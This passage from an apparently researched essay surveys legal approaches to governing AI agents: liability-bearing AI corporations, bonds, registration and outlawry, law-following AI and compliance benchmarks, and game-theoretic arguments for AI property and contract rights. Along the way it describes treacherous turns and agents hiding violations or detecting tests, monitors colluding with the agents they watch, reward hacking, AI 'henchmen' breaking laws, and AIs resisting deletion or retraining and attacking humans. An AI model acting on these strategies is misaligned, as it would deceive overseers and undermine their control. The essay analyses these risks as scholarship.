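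Arbel and colleagues argue that these incentives keep most of an A-corp's power with agents that share its manager's goals, because a manager that gives wide powers to an agent with different goals risks losing the A-corp's money to it. Suppose an agent with orders to book a flight to Istanbul runs an A-corp, and another with orders to book one to Copenhagen asks to join. The first might let the second look up taxis to the airport, but not buy tickets. As a result, the A-corp behaves like a single actor and acquires a thick identity without anybody having to look inside an AI.

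Managers will sometimes misjudge other agents, but Arbel and colleagues expect market selection to help correct for this. If an A-corp's agents have conflicting goals, they will squander its money until it can't pay for computing power and fails, so the A-corps that survive will tend to have coherent goals. This argument is weaker, because an A-corp could defraud many people before it failed. Competition also favours whatever makes money, so it will favour honest A-corps only if courts catch the dishonest ones often enough.

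Agents could also misuse the limit on liability. Suppose the ten copies persuade their owner to set up a second A-corp with only $20 in its account, and do all their lying through it. A court can take at most $20 from it, the value of two customers, so the expected loss is one customer and the gain is still 20 customers. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding A-corps to discourage this, and courts could pursue the owner. A legal minimum balance for each account would be a more direct remedy.

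Fines are less likely to deter agents when the owner of an A-corp and its agents want different things. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owner might then take all the A-corp's money as dividends and close it down. Agents that expected this would have less to lose from a fine. Yet differing goals are the main reason to deter agents directly, since an owner can't be relied on to control an agent whose goals the owner doesn't know. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its agents spend some of the money on their own goals, which comes close to giving AI property of its own.

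### Ships and outlaws

Leibo and colleagues are particularly concerned with agents whose owners nobody can find. They cite a precedent from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if its owners don't appear. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or suspend its software.

They compare the loss of an agent's registration to medieval outlawry, in which courts with little state backing could withdraw the law's protection from an offender and leave private people free to punish him. An agent that lost its registration would lose access to the most desirable AI models, and other agents would refuse to serve it because they could be sanctioned for serving it. The law might also let other agents seize its assets.

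Outlawry works only if people can recognise the outlaw. Leibo and colleagues point out that humans find it difficult and costly to change their fingerprints and social relationships, while an agent may be able to clone itself and get new credentials. A register would therefore have to make starting over costly, as eBay does for new sellers.

Leibo and colleagues consider one design that gives each agent a permanent identifier and punishes only the wrongdoer. In the example, the other nine copies would carry on and take over the outlaw's list. Another design defines an agent by its relationships, such as those with its creator, its supervisor and the agents it works with. If one copy lied, its supervisor and fellow copies might face closer monitoring or lose some of their capacity, and later copies would inherit the bad reputation. All ten copies would then have something to lose, whether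 or not they shared a goal.

This shared punishment could be unfair to users. A family's holiday assistant might come from the same line of agents as the one that lied, and could be put on probation for a fraud the family had nothing to do with. Shared punishment also encourages agents to report one another only if they can see what the others are doing. Otherwise, it mostly penalizes agents for being related to an offender.

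### Money held in advance

Roman slave owners could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and their liability for the slave's dealings was limited to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version, in which an AI agent must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it may do.

Eric Alston, a law professor at the University of Wyoming, proposes that marketplaces require an AI agent to post a bond with them to get the credential it needs to trade (Legal Theory Blog, *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*, 2026). If the agent did anything on a defined list, it would automatically forfeit the bond, and the marketplace could use the credential to shut it out. The proposal is aimed mainly at agents whose owners are anonymous, penniless or beyond a court's reach, and at harms that many agents cause together although each agent seems innocuous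 on its own. A court can collect damages only from an identifiable defendant who can pay, but the marketplace would already hold the bond. Alston argues that some cryptocurrency networks and large commercial platforms have already tested similar arrangements on anonymous and hostile users.

A bond also deters the agent that finishes its job on Friday, because money it forfeits on Wednesday can't be spent on its task. In the example, suppose each copy posts a $500 bond out of money it would otherwise spend on winning its own customers. A copy with a 50% chance of forfeiting the bond expects to lose 25 customers by lying. This holds whether or not the copies share a goal, so the marketplace doesn't have to work out their thick identity.

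But the ten bonds tie up $5,000, and honest copies have to post them too. A large travel company could afford this more easily than a small one. The penalty also can't exceed the bond. Deterring a lie that won 60 customers would require a bond of more than $1,200, and no agent could post enough to cover a catastrophe.

Deciding exactly when an agent should forfeit its bond is also difficult. If the marketplace keeps the bond once 5% of a copy's customers complain, the copy may learn to lie to 4% of them, or to people who seldom complain. Alston declines to recommend an ideal bond for this reason. Legal Theory Blog reports that he expects any penalty rule to become part of what an agent optimises, and expects agents to adapt to it faster and more completely than people usually do. He therefore leaves room for human discretion and thinks it is healthy for rules to vary between settings.

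### Agents that wait

All these penalties work better when somebody is likely to notice the offence, so Krier's argument that software is cheaper to watch and test than people matters a great deal. In the example, with a 50% chance of detection, a fine on the shared account must exceed $400 to deter copies that share a goal. If monitoring raised the chance to 90%, a $225 fine would be enough. A developer could also give copies of the agent a chance to lie in a simulated market, and withdraw the model if they lied.

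A developer can store every message an agent sends and still not understand why the agent sent it, which is part of Kolt's concern. No human staff could read millions of messages a day, so other AI systems would have to read most of them, and those systems might collude with the agents they were watching. The travel company has the easiest access to its own agents' messages, but it profits from their lies.

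A more serious difficulty is what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its real goals once it is powerful enough to succeed. Arbel and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, because an A-corp would give such an agent resources that it might otherwise struggle to collect. If the ten copies learned to hide their lies, the chance of a $500 fine might fall from 50% to 10%. Their expected loss would then fall from 25 customers to five, and they would start lying. Their goals would not have changed, and their record of honesty would not have shown that this could happen.

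Krier's tests would expose these copies only if the tests included the new way of hiding and the copies couldn't tell they were being tested. The second condition may become harder to meet, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trying to find out how their test worked. An agent that obeyed the law without the threat of a penalty would avoid this problem, but developers would have to know how to build one.

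Arbel and colleagues reply that misaligned agents would look for resources anyway, and that A-corps would at least keep those resources where courts could see and confiscate them. An agent that can prosper lawfully also gains less by rebelling. Both points are persuasive only while the courts are stronger than the agent, and its lawful profits may help it become powerful enough to ignore a court order.

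They also expect other A-corps to help stop a rebel, because they profit from an orderly market. This assumes that the A-corps have separate interests. If copies of one model ran thousands of A-corps and shared a goal, the A-corps might behave as one and have no reason to oppose each other, even though the register would list them separately. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could require developers to train their models in different ways, so that AI systems don't all have the same goals. Lee's mixed markets suggest that even this may not be enough to make agents check one another.

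## Can AI systems be built to follow the law without being deterred by it?

The travel company's ten copies would start lying to customers as soon as they learned to hide it. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a "bad man" with much the same attitude, who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. He keeps a contract only if a lawsuit would cost him more than he would gain by breaking it.

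The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described another attitude, which he called the internal point of view. People who take it treat a rule as a standard for judging their own conduct and other people's. They stop at a red light on an empty road because the light is red. They have to accept the rule as a guide, but they don't have to think it is morally right.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI agents. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it serves its principal loyally and breaks the law whenever this helps the principal. A good henchman is often careful to obey the law, because its principal may be held liable for what it does, but it has no other reason to obey. The paper proposes that developers build agents that are loyal only within the law. Whether an AI can really accept a rule is disputed, but the proposal only requires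 an agent that behaves as if it does.

### Filling the gaps in instructions

An agent that accepts the law still has to work out what people expect of it, and its instructions won't cover every case. Contracts have gaps too. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Parties leave gaps because they can't think of everything, because drafting is expensive, or because a court couldn't verify some of the facts. Sometimes they deliberately leave a question for a judge, who will know more when it arises. Courts and customs then supply the missing terms.

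*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI's actions in training, is an incomplete contract too. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle collecting points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors routine and largely unavoidable, so they think better drafting won't be enough.

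Suppose a robot scores one point for each box it moves. It can move 120 boxes an hour by a direct route that knocks over a vase, or 100 by going round the vase. It takes the direct route because breaking the vase doesn't lower its score. A worker paid 20 cents a box would go round, giving up $4 an hour to avoid having to pay for a $50 vase.

The developer could subtract 50 points for breaking the vase, which would cut the direct route's score to 70 and make the robot go around. But the boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients, who believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. No list of penalties can cover every case, so the robot would need normative competence, the worker's ability to foresee what others will condemn.

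Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that fines and lost business would carry over easily to AI. But people also punish themselves through guilt and shame, and even small children object when somebody breaks the rules of a game they have just learned. Developers might build something like guilt and shame into an AI system by having it count a loss whenever it predicts that a human community would judge its action wrongful.

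This changes the calculation for the travel agent. Let G be its gain from a lie, p the chance of punishment and F the penalty. Let q be the agent's own estimate of the chance that the lie is illegal, and C the loss it has learned to attach to illegal acts. It stays honest if

pF + qC > G.

Suppose an AI agent would gain 20 customers by lying, and a fine would be as bad for it as losing 50. If only the fine deters it, it will lie whenever the chance of punishment is below 40%. If training also makes it count an illegal act as a loss of 100 customers, and it is 90% sure that the lie is illegal, it counts a loss of 90 even when nobody could find out, which outweighs the 20 it would gain. Every copy of the agent has the same trained-in loss, so a court doesn't have to work out whether the copies share a goal.

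A large enough gain would still outweigh the loss. The agent would tell a lie that won 200 customers even if it were certain that the lie was illegal. Someone who takes Hart's point of view doesn't trade off the law against the gain in this way, and O'Keefe et al. likewise treat the law as a limit on what an agent may do for its principal. But they would allow an agent to run some legal risk, so its estimate of q would still matter. If it thought a misleading wording was only 10% likely to be illegal, it would count a loss of just 10 customers and use the wording.

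### Which laws, and whose reading of them

O'Keefe and his co-authors give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and to the basic law on compensating people for harm, but don't insist that agents obey every law. The law would impose these duties on the agents directly without giving them any rights, so the agents would not be legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel for this status in Spanish law, but doubts whether developers can build agents that reliably obey.

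Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, with some reliability, and can look up changes in the law. This makes a general instruction to obey the law more realistic, though a model that can explain the law will not necessarily obey it.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys legal alignment, a broader field that includes law-following AI. Legal alignment means designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Developers can borrow the content of laws, the methods judges use to interpret them, and legal relationships such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. For example, an assistant with access to a bank account might have to avoid conflicts of interest and ask before doing anything its user hadn't clearly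 authorised.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who leaves the work to three AI agents. One copies material from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and the third writes glowing forecasts for investors. Together they could breach the websites' terms, infringe a patent and commit fraud, although the founder asked for none of this. Law-following agents would check what they were allowed to copy and keep the forecasts honest.

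The AI system would also have to determine which country's law applied. The founder might be in Texas, the servers in Ireland and the investors in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list the possible choices but leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make them. This is a large gap, because whoever chooses the jurisdiction also chooses the rules. The field is still young, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to record a consensus.

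Interpretation raises a similar problem. Suppose a company instructs its AI system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out who runs an anonymous account, using only public information. A textualist, who goes by the plain meaning of the words, might conclude that public information isn't private. A purposivist, who considers the instruction's purpose, would probably refuse. Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal methods can make such decisions more principled, for instance by comparing the request with earlier cases. But judges who use these methods often disagree. The losing party in court can appeal, whereas the account's owner might never learn that the AI had made a decision they could challenge.

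The main argument for using law, despite these difficulties, is that voters have some say in it, while most people have none in the values that a developer trains into a model. In 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and many people concluded that the company was imposing its employees' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent is more justified in overriding its user to enforce a democratic law than to enforce a company's opinions.

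### Refusing an order

Refusal matters most in government. An official who breaks the law may go to prison, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander-in-chief. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI henchman in the same job would not be deterred by any risk to itself, only by the risk of getting its principal into trouble, and legal immunity may protect a principal in government. A leader could then use AI to carry out an illegal order that once required hundreds of people, any of whom might have refused.

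They compare AI agents with corporations, which the law also tries to make lawful from the start. A state charters corporations only for lawful purposes, directors breach their duties if they deliberately cause a corporation to break the law, and a court can dissolve it for repeated offences. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, likewise argue that before the government uses AI agents to exercise its power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to.

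The case for law-following AI seems stronger in government than in business. Customers can sue a dishonest travel company, but an official who gives an illegal order may control the people who would investigate it.

### Tests of compliance

There is little evidence that current models have the attitude Hart described. In the duopoly experiment, a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect until a program enforced it. But the ban was only part of the agents' instructions, so the experiment didn't test a disposition that a developer had deliberately trained into a model.

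*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law when a user makes an ordinary, harmless request. A program checks the details the agent enters into a software tool, so the scoring doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. The tests cover only single steps, although many offences take several. The researchers also had trouble creating extra versions of the requests. In the worst category, the agent used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials, and the researchers had to discard the rest.

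*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a test with more temptation. It breaks regulations into small rules that a program can check, then tracks everything an agent does with its tools, so a good final result can't hide a violation. The test puts agents under four kinds of pressure: authority, urgency, empathy and obfuscation. Under strong combined pressure, GPT-4o appears to have completed 96.8% of its tasks but followed the rules in only 38.5%, and to have done both in 37.3%.

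If so, the model completed the task in nearly every run in which it followed the rules. This suggests it may often have broken rules it could have followed and still completed the task, unless the tasks on which it complied were easier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But *Beyond Goodhart's Law* reports that, across the models it tested, success under pressure often came with much worse compliance.

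Such tests are still unusual. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that most evaluations of agents measure only whether they complete a task, and that no known evaluation systematically tests whether agents respect legal limits in real use. This slightly understates what *EU-Agent-Bench* does, but that test covers only part of the problem.

None of these results can distinguish Holmes's bad man from someone who accepts the law. A better experiment would give an agent the same chance to break a rule twice, once when it believed it was being watched and once when it believed it wasn't. The bad man would behave worse when unwatched. The experiment could still fail if the agent realised that both situations were tests, and Kolt and colleagues report that some models can do this.

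Training models to do well on such tests could also backfire. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a finding from economics that teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can be better. A developer that rewards a model for passing a compliance test might likewise teach it to commit only the violations that the test misses. Kolt and colleagues recommend having people try to provoke violations that the standard tests don't cover. They also suggest giving humans the same tasks, since human compliance would be a fairer benchmark than perfect obedience.

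### Where the law is a poor guide

An AI system that obeyed the law perfectly could still do much harm. For example, a chatbot could persuade a lonely man to drop his friends without committing any offence. Kolt and colleagues accept this and call legal alignment a "lower bound", to which developers must add other standards. That is reasonable, but it means companies will still choose many of their models' values. The law is also likely to have the most gaps where a technology is new. An agent that obeyed every Massachusetts law in 1850 could have run a railway without compensating workers who were injured as Farwell was.

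Legislators also wrote most laws for people, who work slowly and get tired. One resident who asks a town council for its records is exercising a right, but a million AI agents doing so on the same morning could shut the office down. Other laws may be too strict for a machine that never breaks them, because legislators expect people to break some rules occasionally. Most people would want a self-driving car to exceed the speed limit if its passenger was dying.

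Kolt and colleagues reply that legislators may have to change some laws, and that human laws might slow AI systems down, giving people time to intervene. But a law has this effect only if it requires a slow step, such as a hearing or a signature, and many laws don't.

A capable system might also find loopholes that no lawyer has noticed. Kolt and colleagues observe that lawyers already exploit loopholes for their clients, and suggest using AI to find and close them first. But a loophole found by a lawyer usually spreads slowly enough for a legislature to respond, whereas thousands of agents could use a new one the same day. Kolt and colleagues also want AI systems to respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. A system that did so would leave loopholes alone, but this assumes that developers can instil that respect, and the problem arises because systems lack it.

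I find the objection about unjust laws the hardest to answer. Governments have passed laws supporting slavery and racial persecution, and Kolt and colleagues say clearly that a well-aligned AI would not comply with them. They are less certain about cases such as a tax that harms a minority too weak to change it through elections. An AI could follow international human rights law when national law violates it.

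Somebody still has to decide which laws, if any, an AI should disobey. If the developer decides, it regains some of the power over other people's values that law-following was meant to take away. If the AI decides, its users can no longer rely on it to follow the law. If nobody makes exceptions, the AI offers less protection against officials who can change the law than against those who break it. It would refuse a police chief's illegal order to jail the government's critics, but might carry out the same order once a compliant legislature had made it legal.

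### Who makes developers do it

Legal alignment takes rules and methods of interpretation from legal systems but mostly leaves out enforcement against the agent. This avoids several of the problems with fining software, because an agent that accepted the law could follow it without having assets, a lasting identity or a fear of losing customers. Kolt and colleagues still include legal sanctions among the ways to secure compliance, and insist that legal alignment doesn't replace the liability of developers and users.

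Some enforcement is necessary because many people would prefer an AI henchman, an agent willing to break the law for them. A company that wanted to hide its profits from the tax authorities would have little use for an agent that refused to help. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest fines and liability for people who build or use AI henchmen. They also suggest that, in areas such as government, anyone who wants to use an agent should first have to show that it follows the law.

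A developer who honestly tried to build a law-following agent could still fail such a check, because, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably follow any set of constraints. Developers can use the law as a target for alignment, but they still need a method for achieving it. Regulators would also need better tests. They can use current tests to find that an agent broke a rule, but not to establish that it would follow the rule when the stakes were higher and nobody was looking.

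O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest using technical measures to keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. This could stop someone from running thousands of them, but not from running one small enough for a home computer.

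## Would property and contract rights for AI keep the peace?

Developers can't yet reliably build an AI system that accepts the law, so some researchers ask how people could live with systems that pursue their own goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let such systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, because both sides would gain more from trading than from attacking each other. They don't claim that AI systems deserve the rights, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the systems can feel anything.

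The proposal applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), Salib says he and Goldstein assume the AGI is partially misaligned, meaning it wants some things that people don't want but doesn't oppose everything they value. It has a chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak to fit this description because people can still switch them off. They don't think any law could restrain a system that could defeat humanity with almost no losses.

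### Two sides with a reason to attack

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If a company finds that its system's goals overlap with its own by 40%, and it could build a replacement with an overlap of 80%, it will want to delete or retrain the first system. A capable system would expect this and resist, since it can't pursue its goals after deletion. The police and perhaps the army would help the company, so the system would have a reason to disable them too.

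Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "AIs" and "humans", who each choose to attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are illustrative. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 because it takes over what the other would have used, while a war between two attackers destroys much of what they are fighting over. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing if they don't. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and humans face the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each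 by keeping the peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but without the next round in which a merchant could punish a cheat, because a successful attack ends the interaction.

Penalties don't help at this point. An AI that already expects deletion has nothing further to lose by breaking the law.

### A bare right not to be harmed

Some philosophers want to protect AI systems from the worst treatment in case they can suffer. Such a law might stop owners from deleting a system or changing its goals, but owners could still make it work for them all day. Salib and Goldstein ask whether the law would also keep the peace. Under it, humans would choose between exploiting the AIs and ignoring them, and the AIs would choose between attacking and obeying.

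| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

With these numbers, exploited AIs do better by obeying (1,500 rather than 1,000), and humans do better by exploiting obedient AIs than by ignoring them (3,500 rather than 3,000). The result is a kind of peace, but it depends on humans continuing to exploit the AIs. If humans left the AIs alone out of kindness, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

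It also fails if the numbers change slightly. Suppose a side that attacks alone gets 3,999 rather than 5,000. The law must now divide 3,999 between obedient AIs and the humans who exploit them. The AIs need more than 1,000, or they will rebel, and the humans need more than 3,000, or they will prefer to ignore the AIs, which invites an attack. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, so no division of 3,999 can meet both conditions.

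Even with better payoffs, the AIs would have reason to doubt the promise. Humans must give up whatever the right gives the AIs, so a later legislature would be tempted to repeal it. If the AIs expect that, both sides face the first game again.

### Many small trades

A contract can benefit both parties, so neither has the same reason to regret it. Salib and Goldstein reject the obvious contract, a promise not to fight, because it would be unenforceable. If the AIs broke the promise and won, perhaps no humans would be left to sue, and no court would be left to hear the case.

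Courts can enforce smaller deals. An AI needs computing power and people own the computers, so it might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. At present, neither side could rely on such a deal. The customer could withhold the computing time, and the AI's owner could confiscate it or forbid the deal.

Salib and Goldstein model a single exchange with the same payoffs as in the earlier example of two traders who swap goods by ship. An enforceable contract cuts the payoff for cheating an honest partner from 5 to 2, because the cheater has to pay damages and legal costs. Each side gets 3 if both are honest, so honesty is the better choice even in a single deal.

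A gain of 3 from one exchange is still far less than the 5,000 that an attack could bring. Trade can compete with war only because it can be repeated. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, all of which it would have given up by attacking at the start.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. This is too optimistic. If δ is the weight each side puts on the next round, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. An AI with a δ of 0.99 would value all future trade at 300 and attack, however many rounds there were. Much depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, they are patient enough if they value next year's gains at least about 80% as much as this year's, but hardly anybody would be patient enough if they traded once a year.

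Trade worth more than 5,000 makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. If future trade is worth 5,100, a side will strike first when it sees more than a 9% chance of being attacked. If the trade is worth 15,000, it will keep trading unless it puts that chance above 91%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could take whatever a weak AI produced, so paying for it would signal that they meant to keep trading.

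Contract rights are worth little without property rights and the right to sue for damage. If an AI couldn't own property, others could take any money it won in a lawsuit. If it couldn't sue for damage, a customer could get its work in exchange for a promise not to delete it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of merchants it accused. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't collect a debt from someone in prison.

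Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to privacy or the right to copy or improve themselves, since these rights could make AIs stronger or harder to assess. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which cannot vote.

They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less Hindu-Muslim conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but neither group in these cases was about to become far more capable than the other.

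### Law before values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson makes a broader case for relying on law. He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want to know whether they could earn a living there, buy what they needed and be safe from robbers, and few would choose a country by a survey of its people's values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way, and care more about whether both sides accept the same law than about whether robots share their values.

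He expects robots and people to be useful trading partners while they are about equally capable. Later, when robots are far more capable, humans would be like people who retire abroad. They would have few skills to sell and would live off their property, so they would mainly need neighbours who respected it.

Some readers objected that the robots would exterminate the pensioners. Hanson replies in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could kill retired people now and don't. It would be hard to organise, and everyone who took part would have to worry about being in the next group killed. Retired people also have friends and business partners who would resist. He therefore wants robots to live among people and use the same institutions, and warns against treating them as property.

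*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) makes a similar case for AI agents and contrasts it with "AI control", which tries to stop untrustworthy systems from gaining independence. Barnett thinks an AI that can pursue its goals lawfully has less reason to escape or to deceive people about those goals. He sees AI risk as mainly a problem of poor institutions. He expects a future coup to set some AIs and some humans against others, rather than all AIs against all humans, and thinks the likelihood of a coup depends more on laws and incentives than on each AI's values.

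Hanson and Barnett thus rely on a society in which humans and AIs have mixed interests. Salib and Goldstein's game has only two players, so no third party can defend a victim. Peace in the game depends entirely on what the two sides gain by trading with each other.

### When one side is growing stronger

War wastes resources, so there is normally a way to divide them that both sides would prefer to fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from war, so it would do better to accept any larger share.

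Two political science papers, James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explain why the two sides may fight anyway. If one side is growing stronger, it can't convincingly promise to keep to today's division later, so the other may prefer to fight while it can still win. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible example. Britain and Germany were trading heavily with each other when it began.

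Suppose there are two periods, and the world yields 100 in each. A war cuts the yield to 80 in every period from then on, and the winner gets all of it. Humans have an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance later, because AIs are improving.

If humans attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 80, or 64, in each of the two periods, for a total of 128. If they keep the peace, the AIs can offer them at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period, the AIs are stronger and can set the terms. Humans could then expect only 0.2 × 80, or 16, from fighting, so the AIs need to leave them no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 116 to humans, which is less than 128, so they attack.

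A war now gives humans 128 and AIs 32 on average, or 160 together, while peace would give them 200 together. If they agreed that humans would get 70 in each period, humans would receive 140 in total and the AIs 60, so both would do better than in a war. But in the second period the AIs would be due 30 under the agreement and could expect 64 by fighting, so they would break it.

A court that could enforce the later share would restore the bargain. But it would have to be strong enough to stop the AIs when they would probably defeat humans, and Salib and Goldstein accept that parties can't credibly promise not to destroy the courts. England's Parliament could hold the king to his debts after 1688 because it was strong enough to resist him. Humans and AIs would need an enforcer that stayed stronger than the AIs, and the bargaining example doesn't include one.

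The result depends on who sets the terms in the second period. The AIs would still prefer any share above 64 to a war, so humans could keep 36 if they bargained the AIs down to that level. Peace would then be worth up to 136 to humans, and they wouldn't attack. But they would be betting that they could get favorable terms as the weaker side.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because it enlarges the total instead of dividing it. In the example, trade avoids the trap only if the gains are large enough and humans keep them. If trade brought humans an extra 6 in each period, peace would be worth 128, the same as fighting. Any larger gain would make peace the better choice. But the AIs could take back the second 6, as they took back the rest. Humans who expected this would need to gain more than 12 in the first period to prefer peace.

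### Work that doesn't pay enough

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human work staying useful to AIs, since otherwise the trade that keeps the peace would eventually stop. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would mean losing $500 of legal work.

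An AI could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and has limited computing power. It could use robots to maintain its own servers, but that would take computing power away from the search, so it pays people to do the maintenance.

This shows that the AI would pay people something, but not that they could live on it. Suppose an AI's computing power is worth $100 an hour in its main work, and repairing a server would use three minutes of that computing power. The AI will pay up to $5 for the repair. If a person takes an hour to do the job and needs $10 an hour to live, both could gain from a deal, but the worker wouldn't earn enough to live on.

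Better AI could raise or lower this wage. If the computing power became worth $1,000 an hour, the AI would pay up to $50 for the same repair, which supports Salib and Goldstein's point that more capable AIs may gain more from hiring people. But if the AI also learned to do the repair in six seconds, it would pay at most about $1.70. Comparative advantage doesn't determine which improvement will happen faster.

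People also use things that AIs need. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy rather than computer chips limited an AI, it might seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They argue that a powerful AI might solve the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and that people would keep trading with one another, helped by new inventions from AIs. They describe great human prosperity as possible but not guaranteed.

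Hanson avoids the problem of wages by having people live off income from their property. People who own land or computers could charge AIs rent without working, but this wouldn't help people who own nothing. It also depends on AIs respecting property rights when they no longer need the owners, which is when Salib and Goldstein expect trade to stop protecting anyone.

### AIs that need only one another

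Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the farmer and the hens applies here, since AIs might keep their promises to one another and still rob humans. Hanson hopes AIs will protect human property with the same law that protects their own, because each AI will fear being robbed next.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post that examines Hanson's argument, finds it more convincing than it first seems. The post argues that law works when a large majority commits itself to helping whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported, which would be as hard for AIs as for people. Law could protect even powerless humans, provided that enough powerful AIs upheld it and no single AI outweighed the rest. The post treats the example of retired people as weaker evidence, because people leave retirees alone partly out of compassion, which AIs might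 not have.

It sees an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs as the main danger. Suppose an AI owns assets worth 100 and would gain 10 by helping to rob humans. If the robbery raised the AI's own chance of losing everything by 15 percentage points, its expected loss of 15 would exceed the gain of 10, so it would stay out. But if every AI understood that the victims were chosen for being human, the robbery would set little precedent for robbing AIs. The added risk might then be only 2 points, and the AI would join in.

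The post therefore recommends many different kinds of AI, close ties between AIs and people, and the same laws for both. Salib and Goldstein's plan conflicts with this because it would deny AIs several rights that humans have. Those limits might keep AIs weaker for longer, but they would also make the division between humans and AIs part of the law. Copies could create a division too. Salib and Goldstein think the first AGI may amount to a single actor even if it has millions of copies, and such a bloc might outweigh everyone else.

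### Rights that buy power

An AI with a bank account could buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that property and contract rights couldn't make conflict more likely, because in their first game conflict is practically certain without those rights. But the rights could make a conflict worse, because an AI that might have lost a war this year could trade peacefully for ten years, become unbeatable and then attack.

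To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to get human approval before improving itself, stay out of politics and the arms trade, and report how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since a violation such as buying a weapon may cause no immediate harm. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it even if the threat of deletion had not. The A-corps described earlier would make such an AI easier to identify and fine.

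Duties like these could also help when power is shifting. In the worked example, humans have no reason to attack if their later chance of winning is at least 35%, because 100 + 0.35 × 80 = 128. The duties would only have to slow the AIs' growth enough to keep that chance at 35% or higher. But humans would have to enforce them from the start, because they could not do so once the AIs were much stronger.

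Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs took over. This could discourage AIs from attacking, but it wouldn't solve the problem in the example, where humans attack first.

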